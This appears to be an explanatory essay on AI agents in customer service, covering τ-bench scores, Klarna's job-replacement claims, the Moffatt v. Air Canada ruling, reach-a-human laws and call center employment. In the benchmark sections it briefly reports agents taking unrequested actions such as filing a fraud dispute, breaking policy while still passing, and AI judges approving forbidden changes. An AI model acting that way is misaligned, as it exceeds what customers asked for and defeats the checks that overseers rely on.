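Companies can also test an AI agent on simulated customers before it serves real ones. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), one language model played the customer while another acted as the service agent for an online shop or an airline. Most of the team worked at Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service and still develops the test.

In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The AI agent can't see her instructions, so it has to learn what she wants by talking to her. It can look up her order and must follow a written policy.

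The correct result is to return the bottle, which saves her $54.04, rather than make the exchanges, which would save $41.64. To pass, the AI agent must mention both amounts and leave the shop's database exactly as it would be after that one return. The rest of the wording doesn't matter. Grading is fast and objective because the task allows only one correct result.

Sometimes the policy requires the AI agent to refuse. For example, an airline customer can't change a basic economy ticket but may be able to cancel it and book another. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the instructions of GPT-4o, the best model they tested, its success rate on airline tasks fell from 33% to 11%. On shop tasks, it fell only from 61% to 57%, probably because the shop's rules are closer to common sense.

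### Why success on every try is rarer

An AI agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time, because both the simulated customer and the AI agent can word things differently. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured how often an AI agent passes the same task on every one of *k* tries. If its chance of passing a task once is *p*, its chance of passing *k* times is *p* to the power of *k*, and the measure averages this over all tasks. (If it passes *c* of *n* trials, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials.)

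Two AI agents with the same average score on one try can differ in how often they pass a task four times in a row. Suppose one agent always passes three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 75% chance of passing each task on every try. Both average 75% on one try. The first also passes 75% of the tasks on all four tries, but the second passes only 32% on average (0.75⁴).

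GPT-4o passed 61% of shop tasks on a single try, but less than 25% on all eight tries. If its chance of passing had been 61% on every task, it would have passed only about 2% on all eight, so it must have handled some tasks reliably and others erratically.

Most customers ask only once, so the success rate on one try better estimates how many get the right result. The stricter measure of repeated success shows whether two customers with the same request can expect the same treatment. Companies can also use it to judge how far to trust a successful demonstration. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes a Microsoft test of whether an AI agent can succeed twenty times in a row.

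### Scores in 2026

Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that the best models now routinely score above 80% on the original shop and airline tasks, and on the telephone company tasks added later. In March 2026 Sierra introduced a harder test, set in a bank with 698 internal documents. The average task requires information from about 19 of them and between nine and ten actions, such as freezing a card.

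GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of the banking tasks in March. GPT-5.5 later passed 37.4% on a single try and 20.6% on all four tries. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists a top score of 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, although its setup may differ from Sierra's. In September, Artificial Analysis announced that it was replacing the banking test in its main index with a test of broader business tasks. Developers have released stronger models since then, so 51.3% probably understates what AI can do now.

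Even when given the relevant documents, the best models in March passed only about 40% of tasks, so finding the right document was not the only difficulty. Some weaker models did what the customer wanted and then took an action nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute after replacing a card.

Telephone calls are harder for AI agents than text. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 tasks from the older domains. With clear American accents and no background noise, the models passed 31–51% of tasks. With varied accents, noise and interruptions, they passed 26–38%, while GPT-5 passed 85% in text. A common problem was that the AI agent misheard a letter in a name or email address and then couldn't verify the customer. The voice models date from December 2025 to February 2026, so newer ones may do better.

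AI agents also do worse when they have to guide a customer through some of the steps, as when fixing a phone, than when they act alone. *DuplexWorld* (2026) cites an earlier finding that success rates fall by 18 to 25 percentage points in these cases.

### What the tests leave out

These tests don't measure whether the customer liked the service. At Alibaba, customers rated chats that AI finished alone much lower than human ones, though they came back no more often afterward. A test that checked only the database could have scored the AI chats as highly as the human ones.

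An AI agent can also pass after breaking a rule. Yao and colleagues give the example of processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. Some tasks also had the wrong expected result, so AI agents that did the right thing failed. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* corrected many of these tasks after outside audits, including one by Amazon.

Companies that serve real customers have no list of correct outcomes to check an AI agent's work against, so many have a second AI read the transcript and judge whether the first did its job. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined 11 simulated conversations in which an AI agent made a change that the policy forbade. One AI judge approved at least 10 of them, and a stronger one approved 6. A simple rule that checked whether any change should have happened caught all 11, but a company often can't apply this rule because it doesn't know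 in advance what should happen. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to distrust resolution rates that rely only on AI judges.

### Company figures and customer surveys

Companies that use AI for support often report good results. Vagaro, which makes booking software for salons, says AI from the customer service company Zendesk resolves 44% of its requests automatically. According to CMSWire's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says AI in Customer Support Is Doing Great*, Vagaro also reports a satisfaction score of about 92% and says requests take 87% less time to resolve.

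Instant answers to 44% of requests would have cut the average time by only 44% if those requests had previously taken as long as the others. For the average to fall by 87%, the remaining requests must also have become faster, or AI must have taken over unusually slow ones. It is also unclear whether the 92% describes all customers or only those whom AI served. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, also reported strong early figures, but its chief executive later conceded that quality had suffered.

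Customers are less enthusiastic. In Gartner's December 2023 survey, 64% of customers said they would prefer that companies not use AI for customer service, and 53% would consider switching to a competitor over it. Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer satisfaction, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in 2025. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, almost four times the rate for AI in general. About four in five did see some benefit, so many people who would rather have a human still benefit from the software.

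### A bad bot and a bot nobody can leave

Surveys and experiments can disagree because they compare AI with different things. People who say they prefer a human probably imagine one who answers quickly and knows the solution. In practice, the alternative may be twenty minutes on hold or, for the shoppers in Fang and colleagues' experiment, nobody. Survey respondents, especially in 2023, may also be remembering scripted chatbots.

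Another reason is that people may dislike being unable to reach a person more than they dislike the software itself. The most common worry in Gartner's survey was that AI would make this harder.

Suppose two companies use the same AI, but one passes customers with unsolved problems to a support agent within two minutes, while the other hides its phone number. The second company's customers have a much better reason to say in a survey that they hate AI.

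The experiments provide little evidence about this problem. At Alibaba, a support agent supervised every chat and could take over. No experiment at Alibaba, T-Tech or the telecommunications company randomly varied how easily customers could reach a human. Such an experiment would be simple to run and would show how much of customers' dislike comes from having no way to reach one.

Giving customers a way to reach a human isn't enough if that person can't do any more than the software. The support agents studied in *Generative AI in Action*, for example, still had to follow Alibaba's rules on refunds.

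### Who pays when a bot is wrong

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after the trip.

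In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy through a link in the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and that customers need not check one part of the site against another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answer accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

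The decision does not bind other courts, but a company would find it hard to argue against the reasoning, since a business is normally also responsible for what its human employees tell customers. The decision does not settle harder cases, such as a customer who tricks the software into promising a free flight. The conversation also took place before ChatGPT came out, so the error is little evidence of how often today's models misstate a policy.

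Few people would spend more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars, as Moffatt did, so liability alone probably gives companies a weak incentive to prevent such mistakes. A company could owe much more if its chatbot gave thousands of customers the same wrong answer and they sued together.

### Laws on reaching a human

Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025 that gives customers the right to speak to a person on request. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, and bars them from relying only on automated answers. It also sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. Companies have until late December 2026 to comply, so nobody knows yet how well the law works.

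The European Union has a narrower rule for financial services sold at a distance. Since June 2026, a customer who deals with a chatbot or similar tool before signing a contract has had the right to ask for a human. The AI Act's separate requirement to tell people that they are dealing with AI does not give them this right.

US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. It would require companies to disclose their use of AI and to transfer callers to a human in the US on request. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans for a rule that would let bank customers reach a human by pressing a single button, but it has not issued one.

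A right to speak to a human protects some support jobs, because a company must employ enough people to answer everyone who asks. The number of jobs protected depends on how good the software is, since customers who get a correct answer right away have little reason to ask for a person. The Spanish law doesn't require these workers to be in Spain, so a company could comply with a call center in Latin America. The American bill would prevent this for callers who ask for a human, so it would restrict offshoring as much as automation.

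## Klarna's replacement of support agents

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in installments, announced that software was doing the work of 700 full-time support agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and quality had suffered. Klarna kept the software running, although the project was called a failure in many headlines. By November 2025 the company said the software was doing the work of 853 agents.

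### The announcement of February 2024

Klarna built its AI assistant on OpenAI's models. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that the average time to resolve a problem dropped from 11 minutes to 2. It expected a financial benefit of $40 million that year.

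The last two figures compare the assistant with human agents who were probably answering harder questions, so they could be accurate even if the same customers would have preferred a human. Alibaba's randomized test compared chats of the same kind, and customers gave lower ratings when AI was involved.

In a CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski said the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outsourced support that year and what it now expected to spend. He said the company had needed about 3,000 agents on average and now needed "a little more than 2,000".

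The assistant therefore took two-thirds of the chats but replaced 23% of the agents (700 of 3,000). The remaining third, about 1.15 million chats a month, needed some 2,300 agents, or one for every 500 chats. Klarna's claim implies one agent for every 3,300 of the assistant's chats. If both numbers are right, a chat that reached a human took six to seven times as much labor as one of the assistant's chats would have. The true difference is probably smaller, because some of the agents may have been answering phone calls and emails. But the gap between the share of chats automated and the share of labor saved is even wider than in the invented example of a company that automates 60% of its contacts.

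### From 2.3 million conversations to 1.3 million errands

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, for *Klarna CEO* (2025), that the assistant was now handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, which about 800 people had previously done. Compared with the earlier figures, it was apparently doing the work of more people while handling far fewer contacts.

The table converts both claims into a workload for one agent, assuming 160 working hours a month and Klarna's figure of 11 minutes for a chat with a human agent.

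| | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What Klarna counted | 2.3 million conversations | 1.3 million errands |
| Claimed equivalent in full-time agents | 700 | 800 |
| Contacts per agent per month | about 3,300 | about 1,600 |
| Contacts per agent per hour | 21 | 10 |
| Chats an agent would need to handle at once | 3.8 | 1.9 |

The later workload is easy to believe, since Alibaba's support agents handle 2.7 chats at once. The earlier workload would be exhausting and would leave no time for breaks or training.

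The most likely explanation is that Klarna changed what it counted. Kantrowitz reports that the assistant still covered two-thirds of chats in 2025. If errands were the same as conversations, total chats would have fallen from about 3.5 million a month to 2 million while Klarna's business was growing. The reported decrease in repeat inquiries could explain only part of that drop. An errand is probably a problem that a customer wanted solved, while a conversation might be any chat that a customer opened, including those the customer abandoned or the assistant passed to a human.

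If an agent could also handle 1,600 errands a month in 2024, 700 agents would have handled about 1.1 million, or about half of the 2.3 million conversations. Klarna may have assumed that only about half of the conversations replaced human work. If so, the assumption was reasonable, and the figure of 700 agents was less inflated than it appears from the number of conversations. The first month may also have included many curious customers with trivial questions, with the assistant taking on harder ones later. Without knowing Klarna's method, outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

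In May 2025 Klarna was still reporting several of the same quality figures as at launch: 25% fewer repeat inquiries, customer satisfaction equal to that of human agents, and an average resolution time of 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna also said the assistant had since learned to explain why a customer had been refused a service. Handling harder questions should have changed at least the average time, so Klarna may have been repeating its launch figures instead of measuring again.

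### How to read a claim of equivalent jobs

To convert software's output into jobs, a company has to estimate how many contacts would otherwise have reached a human, how much of an agent's time each would have taken, and how many hours an agent works. The result depends heavily on these estimates. If each of the 2.3 million conversations replaced 11 minutes of an agent's undivided attention, the assistant did the work of about 2,600 people. If agents handle 2.7 chats at once, as at Alibaba, the number falls to about 980. If also only half of those customers would have contacted a human, it falls to 490. A company could defend any of these numbers, and Klarna's figure of 700 is in the lower half of the range.

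An equivalent job may also be one that nobody ever held. Klarna's estimate of how many agents' work its assistant does rose by 22% between February 2024 and November 2025, from 700 to 853. But its active customers increased by 28% in 2025 alone, so the assistant could have reached 853 without taking over a larger share of the work. Most of the additional 153 "agents" are people Klarna would otherwise have needed to serve its new customers.

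Klarna's savings are a useful check on its claims about agents, because a company that needs fewer agents should spend less on them. The original forecast of $40 million for 700 agents comes to about $57,000 per agent per year. That would be a lot for an agent in the Philippines, but outsourcing firms also charge for offices and managers, and many of Klarna's customers speak German or Swedish, which may require more expensive agents. CXM (2025), a trade publication on customer experience, reported savings of around $60 million along with the figure of 853 agents. If that was for one year, the saving per agent had risen to about $70,000, but if it was the total since launch, Klarna was saving less per year than it had forecast.

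### What the accounts show

Klarna's IPO prospectus, filed in March 2025, lists the cost of customer service and operations. The newsletter Fintech Takes noticed that this cost fell more in the year before the assistant launched than in the year after. The table combines these figures with the prospectus's employee numbers, as Banking Dive reported them.

| Year | Customer service and operations cost | Klarna's own employees at year end |
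|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | 5,527 |
| 2023 | $240 million | 4,352 |
| 2024 | $203 million | 3,422 |

The 2024 drop of $37 million does not confirm the promised $40 million, although the amounts are close. Klarna had based its figure on a comparison with a budget, not with the previous year's spending. Customers also bought 14% more through Klarna in 2024, which should have produced more questions. Adjusted for growth in purchases, the cost fell about as much in 2024, the assistant's first year (26%), as in 2023, without it (25%).

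Klarna was already using AI to advise support agents before it launched the assistant, which may explain some of the earlier decline in costs. The easy savings may also have run out by the end of 2023, and costs might have stopped falling without the assistant. The accounts don't show whether they would have.

Klarna reported in May 2025 that its customer service cost per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years, with steady customer satisfaction, according to Customer Experience Dive. This figure has the same problem, because almost half of that period came before the assistant launched.

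Klarna's support costs were $51 million in the last quarter of 2025, up 10% from a year earlier, or 2% after adjusting for exchange rates, according to its *Form 6-K* (2026). Purchases grew by 32%, so support costs still fell relative to the size of the business.

That improvement had almost stopped by the second quarter of 2026, when Klarna spent $58 million on customer service and operations, compared with $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Purchases rose by 18% and active customers by 8%, so the cost fell by only 3% per dollar of purchases and rose by about 5% per customer. (The two quarters use different accounting definitions, so these figures do not show a $7 million increase in six months.) Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* credits "AI-enabled productivity gains" in general terms with keeping down operating costs across the company.

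Klarna's business is still growing. Its latest results, for the third quarter of 2026, show 122 million active customers, 7% more than a year earlier, and 10% more purchases (Klarna, 2026). Lower demand for its services is therefore unlikely to explain why it needs fewer agents.

### Was it a reversal?

Reports that Klarna was retreating began with an interview Siemiatkowski gave to Bloomberg in May 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna, he said, would now invest in human support and make sure customers could always reach a person. Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas* described this as "rowing back", and other outlets wrote similar stories.

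A week later, Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the headlines were wrong and that Klarna was giving the assistant more work. But he admitted that he tended to predict things would happen in three months when they would probably take three years.

The details of the Bloomberg interview mostly support him. Klarna was testing what he called an "Uber-type of setup", in which people log in from home and answer customers. He hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents at outsourcing firms, so they would take jobs from other humans rather than from the assistant. Klarna wanted people who knew the company better to handle the difficult conversations. Even the remark about quality is ambiguous, because he could have meant the assistant, cheap outsourced support or both.

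Customers could also ask for a human agent from the beginning. Siemiatkowski called that option important in the CBS interview in early 2024, so the promise of May 2025 was less new than it sounded. The quality of human support may have changed, but Klarna has not published waiting times or satisfaction scores for customers who asked for a person.

The hiring was also modest. *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (The Star, September 2025) reported just over two dozen open positions at the whole company. About 15–20% of Klarna's roughly 3,000 employees normally leave each year, so it would have needed to hire 450 to 600 people a year to stay the same size. However, those vacancies might not include workers in the Uber-style pilot, and Klarna has not said how many workers the pilot has.

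"Reversal" therefore describes Siemiatkowski's change of tone about people quite well, but not what happened to the software. He had earlier said that AI could already do every job humans do, and he now described good human service as an advantage over competitors. Support costs per customer rose in 2026, as one would expect if Klarna were paying more for better human agents, but this is weak evidence because the same line in the accounts includes other operations.

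Nearly all the evidence for Klarna's account comes from Klarna, which had reasons to sound both bold and careful about AI. It was preparing to sell shares, and Siemiatkowski had said he wanted the company to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", so a retreat would have embarrassed him in front of investors. But a promise of human service might reassure customers who dislike chatbots.

### Klarna's employees were not its support agents

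Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna did not employ support agents itself but bought their work from outsourcing firms. The decline in Klarna's workforce from 5,527 to 3,422 employees therefore came almost entirely from other jobs, such as engineering and marketing. News stories often use the 700 agents to explain this decline, or the reverse, although the two figures refer to different people.

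Klarna laid off about 800 people in 2022 because investors had become less willing to fund companies like it, and none of those laid off were support agents. Since then it has shrunk mainly by not replacing people who leave. Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (December 2024) reported that AI had made this possible. Five months later Klarna's CEO, Siemiatkowski, said that AI was not the only reason for the smaller staff, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO*. The company had decided to shrink and told its employees so.

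The dates support the more cautious version. Klarna stopped recruiting in October 2023, but its workforce fell by 21% over 2023 as a whole. At normal rates of departure, three months without hiring would explain a drop of only about 4 or 5%, so Klarna must have been shrinking for most of the year, before it froze hiring or launched the assistant.

Klarna expects to keep shrinking. At the end of 2025 it had about 2,800 employees, 49% fewer than three years earlier. Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, reports that Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs. If 20% left each year and Klarna replaced none of them, it would reach that number in about two years, so the forecast leaves room for a fair amount of hiring. Siemiatkowski also said that pay had risen by nearly 50% because the company was more profitable. The outsourced agents whose work the assistant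 took over presumably did not share in that increase.

Much less is known about those agents. ITPro's *Klarna's AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people* reported a 2024 post in which Siemiatkowski wrote that the outsourcing firms together employed about 200,000 people and that the agents would move to other clients. Many may well have done so, but an outsourcing firm that moves 700 experienced agents to another client can hire 700 fewer people for that client. The loss then falls on job applicants. No published study seems to have followed the agents, so the number of people who lost a job in the best-known example of AI replacing support workers is unknown.

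### Salesforce, Commonwealth Bank and Uber

Salesforce, whose software Klarna had dropped in favor of its own, said it needed fewer support staff because of AI agents. In a podcast interview published around the start of September 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. This was a count of staff, whereas Klarna's 700 was an estimate of equivalent work.

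Many reports described Salesforce's figure of 4,000 as layoffs. Salesforce said that AI had reduced the number of support cases, so it was no longer filling vacancies for support engineers, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into other work such as sales. Some of the 4,000 therefore still worked for the company. Salesforce did not publish how many had left, moved or lost their jobs. Its annual reports give only total employment, and the layoff notices that American employers file with state governments don't cover people who quit or change departments. Outsiders therefore could not confirm the figure, which came from a company that sells the AI agents Benioff was praising.

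Benioff also said that AI was handling about half of customer conversations. The 44% cut in staff is surprisingly close to that share, given that two-thirds of the chats at Klarna accounted for the work of less than a quarter of the agents. Either the conversations that Salesforce automated were about as difficult as the rest, or the transfers and unfilled vacancies had other causes besides AI.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to cut far fewer jobs and failed. In July 2025 it told 45 customer service workers that their jobs were redundant after it introduced a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones.

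In August the bank withdrew the redundancies and apologized. It conceded that it had not properly considered everything relevant to its staffing needs and that the jobs were not redundant. The workers could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave. The bot may have worked as intended, since it could have removed 2,000 simple calls a week while other calls increased by more than that.

Of these companies, only Commonwealth Bank had to defend its reasoning to people who could check it. The bank employed its workers directly, and they had a union and knew how long the queues were. Klarna's customer service agents worked for other firms, so they had little chance to contest the claim that software was doing their work. The Commonwealth Bank case involved only 45 jobs at a bank with tens of thousands of employees, and one correction doesn't show how often companies make the same mistake.

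In July 2026, Uber announced a 10% cut to its customer service team, compared with Salesforce's 44%. The percentage alone doesn't show how many people left, or whether software or cheaper employees elsewhere took over their work. Uber has also long outsourced some of its support, so its own team is only part of the workforce that answers riders and drivers. A cut in support staff doesn't necessarily point to AI, either. In May 2020, Uber eliminated about 3,700 jobs, mostly in support and recruiting, because the pandemic had left it with far fewer rides.

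## Call center employment in the United States, India and the Philippines

Call centers worldwide employed about 5% fewer people in mid-2026 than at the end of 2023. The US lost a few percent of its customer service jobs over a similar period, but the Philippines, the largest center for outsourced calls, was still adding workers in 2025. These totals include any support agents whom other employers hired when companies like Klarna and Uber needed fewer.

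### Eight quarters of decline

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce analytics company Revelio Labs, estimates that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

This is an average decline of about 2.2% a year, roughly half the rate at which the number of US bank tellers fell between 2016 and 2025. Research firms estimate that there are 15 to 17 million agents worldwide, so 5.3% would be 800,000 to 900,000 jobs.

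The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but many other things changed in those years. Revelio Labs also compares call centers with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in the two moved together until ChatGPT was released in November 2022, after which call center employment stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing. This comparison is stronger evidence of an effect from AI than the timing alone, because a weak economy would presumably have hurt other office jobs too.

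Few people who leave call centers reach the better-paid office jobs that are still growing. Among those who move to another job, only 10.8% go into technical support, software, data or "customer success", which means helping business clients get more out of a product. Their median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half of all those who change jobs go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Call center workers may have had similar prospects before AI, though, so these figures don't show that leaving has become harder.

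### Counting workers from online profiles

Revelio Labs builds its headcounts largely from public profiles on professional networking sites such as LinkedIn. It uses software to sort the job titles people give themselves into occupations, and counts someone as employed in a job between the start and end dates on their profile. It then weights the data to compensate for countries and occupations in which few people have a profile.

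This method is fast and covers countries with poor official statistics. But many support agents have no profile, and no weighting can show whether they lose jobs at the same rate as agents who have one. Job titles also change, so a support agent who becomes a "customer experience specialist" may drop out of the count while doing the same work.

Late profile updates cause errors in both directions. People who lose a job often leave it on their profile for months, which hides part of a decline. New employees can also be slow to add a job, which makes recent employment look too low. Revelio Labs adjusts for these delays, but estimates for the latest quarters depend most on the adjustment, so it is less certain that the decline is getting steeper than that there is a decline. Slow updates are unlikely to explain two full years of decline.

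Profiles also give a selective picture of where people go next. Someone who leaves a call center for an office job has a reason to update their profile, while someone who becomes a delivery driver or stops working may not bother. Actual outcomes could therefore be worse than the published ones.

### Why the Philippines kept growing

The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines counted about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue in its industry in 2025. The part of the industry that includes call centers grew 3.7% that year, adding about 60,000 workers to reach 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

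Call center employment can grow in the Philippines while falling worldwide. The Philippines has only about a tenth of the world's call center workers, so if its total grew by 3.7% while the worldwide total fell by 2.2%, employment elsewhere fell by about 2.9%.

Some of the Philippine growth probably came from work that left richer countries. Suppose an American company closes a call center with 100 agents and hires an outsourcing firm in Manila, which needs only 80 because software answers the simple questions. The US loses 100 jobs and the Philippines gains 80, for a net loss of 20. Counting only US jobs would overstate the loss from automation fivefold, and the Philippine figures would show no loss at all.

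The figures are harder to reconcile for middle-income countries, where Revelio Labs finds that call centers have stalled or shrunk. This is probably because the Philippine figure of 1.68 million also includes back-office work for foreign clients, such as bookkeeping and processing insurance claims, which could have grown while the number of people answering customers did not. Different dates explain little of the discrepancy, because all of 2025 falls within Revelio Labs' eight quarters of decline.

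Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, is more optimistic, Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Slok says Philippine call center employment has nearly doubled since 2016, to 2 million, though this figure appears to cover the whole outsourcing industry. He calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something when it can be used more efficiently, as happened with coal after steam engines improved. In his view, AI makes each customer contact cheaper, so companies pay for more of them.

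As with bank tellers, this protects jobs only if demand grows enough to offset the labor saved. Job growth in the Philippines doesn't prove that demand has grown that much, because the country may just be taking work from other countries. If Revelio Labs is right, demand has not grown enough to keep total employment from falling.

### The industry's lower targets

The Philippine association expects 1.96 million workers by the end of 2026. In 2022 it aimed for 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028, but it now expects 1.85 to 2.14 million workers and $43.3 to $50.5 billion (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Its president, Jack Madrid, blamed the lower forecast on AI adoption, changes in what clients buy and more competition from other countries.

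The Straits Times argues that the cut looks partly like a correction of an overambitious target. Reaching 2.5 million jobs by 2028 would have required growth of 9.6% a year from 2025, while the best case of 2.14 million requires only about 4%, close to the recent rate. The argument holds only for the best case, because in the worst case the industry would employ about 50,000 fewer people in 2028 than in 2025.

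The old and new targets both imply annual revenue of about $23,500 per worker. The association therefore seems to expect less revenue than it did before, but about the same number of workers per dollar of revenue. AI could still be the reason for the lower targets, because clients that automate simple questions buy less outsourced service, and cheaper service brings in less revenue.

Outsourcing firms are also trying to cut their own costs. TP, one of the largest, aims to save €150 to €170 million a year through AI and other measures, according to Revelio Labs. The chief executive of TaskUs, another outsourcing firm, said AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25% to 50%. These are plans and sales claims, so they don't show how many people will lose their jobs.

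New American restrictions could reduce call center employment in the Philippines even if AI did not. The Federal Communications Commission plans to bring the work back to the US, as would the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act. The Straits Times points out that clients may postpone expanding in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. A slowdown in Philippine hiring over the next year or two would therefore be weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs.

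### India and Jamaica

No comparable count shows how call center employment has changed in India. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, put the industry's total employment at about 5.8 million in the year to March 2025. Most of these people write software or do other technical work, so India could lose many support jobs without a visible change in the total.

Slok points instead to unemployment, which fell between 2021 and July 2026 from around 7% to 6% in India and from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines. But this comparison starts in the middle of the pandemic, and national unemployment rates are too crude to detect job losses in outsourcing. The industry employs fewer than one in 20 Philippine workers. If a tenth of its workers lost their jobs and found no other work, the country's unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. The effect in India would be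 even smaller.

CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to take over tasks in both countries. The World Bank concluded that the Philippines faces a higher risk of AI displacement than its income level would suggest, according to Manila Bulletin (2025). More than 40% of Philippine employment consists of routine tasks that machines might do. Like Frey and Osborne's probabilities, this figure is an estimate of what could be automated, not a count of lost jobs.

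Jamaica, which has a much smaller outsourcing industry, has already lost a third of its outsourcing jobs in two years, leaving about 40,000. Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reports that the new president of the industry's association blamed low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa. The hurricane struck in October 2025, more than a year into the decline, so it can't explain the earlier losses. The association also has a reason to blame problems it can fix, because clients and investors may avoid a business that AI is replacing. Still, Jamaica could have lost the work to cheaper or more productive call centers in other countries.

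The counts differ so much in what they cover that adding them up would make no sense.

| Workers counted | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Call center workers worldwide (Revelio Labs) | Mid-2026 | Down 5.3% since December 2023 |
| Philippine call center and back-office outsourcing workers (industry association) | 1.68 million in 2025 | Up 3.7% in a year |
| Indian technology and outsourcing workers (Nasscom) | About 5.8 million in the year to March 2025 | No separate figure for call centers |
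| Jamaican outsourcing workers (Jamaica Gleaner) | About 40,000 in mid-2026 | Down by a third in two years |
| US customer service representatives (Bureau of Labor Statistics, cited in a trade magazine) | 2.75 million | Down 3.7% since 2023 |

### Software is competing with cheap labor

Wages may explain why the decline started in rich countries. According to Rogelberg, call center workers earn between about $243 and $1,948 a month in the Philippines and an average of $2,866 in the US. Experienced agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of an American software company solved about 2.5 problems an hour. At that speed and 160 hours a month, each solved problem costs $2.50 in wages if the agent earns $1,000 a month, and about $7.20 at the American average.

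Gartner forecast in January 2026 that resolving a customer's problem with generative AI would cost more than $3 by 2030, as Sellers reports. At that price, software would cost much less than an American worker and slightly more than a Filipino one, ignoring the cost of offices and managers. The forecast may well be too high, because Salesforce launched its AI agents in 2024 at a list price of $2 a conversation, and the price of AI of a given quality has fallen quickly. At $1, AI would cost less than most offshore workers too.

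AI can also move work abroad instead of eliminating it. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when software removes language barriers. On eBay, machine translation of listings had increased exports by 17.5%. With live translation, an agent in Manila could answer customers in Osaka, which would move a job from Japan to the Philippines.

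### US customer service representatives

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US had 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023. The latest count cited by Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, is 2,753,000, or 106,000 fewer. The occupation includes many people outside call centers, such as those who handle customers' accounts at insurers and utilities.

The number also fluctuated before companies had language models. The bureau counted about 2.8 million in May 2021, so the recent decline has brought employment only slightly below that level. An effect of AI would be hard to recognize from this series alone.

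The bureau projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall by 5% from 2024 to 2034. The consultants' magazine article gives 10% as a more realistic figure. Either would be a slow decline, especially compared with the loss of almost 4% since 2023. The bureau's forecasts for bank tellers were repeatedly too high, so this one may be too.

The magazine puts annual turnover in US call centers at 30% to 45%. At 30% turnover, employers could have made the whole 3.7% reduction in a single year by leaving one vacancy in eight unfilled. They would still have hired hundreds of thousands of people, although many would have come from other call centers.

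### Young workers in payroll records

If companies shrink by not hiring, the losses should appear first among young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for these losses in records from ADP, which runs the payroll for many American employers. They tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the most exposed group.

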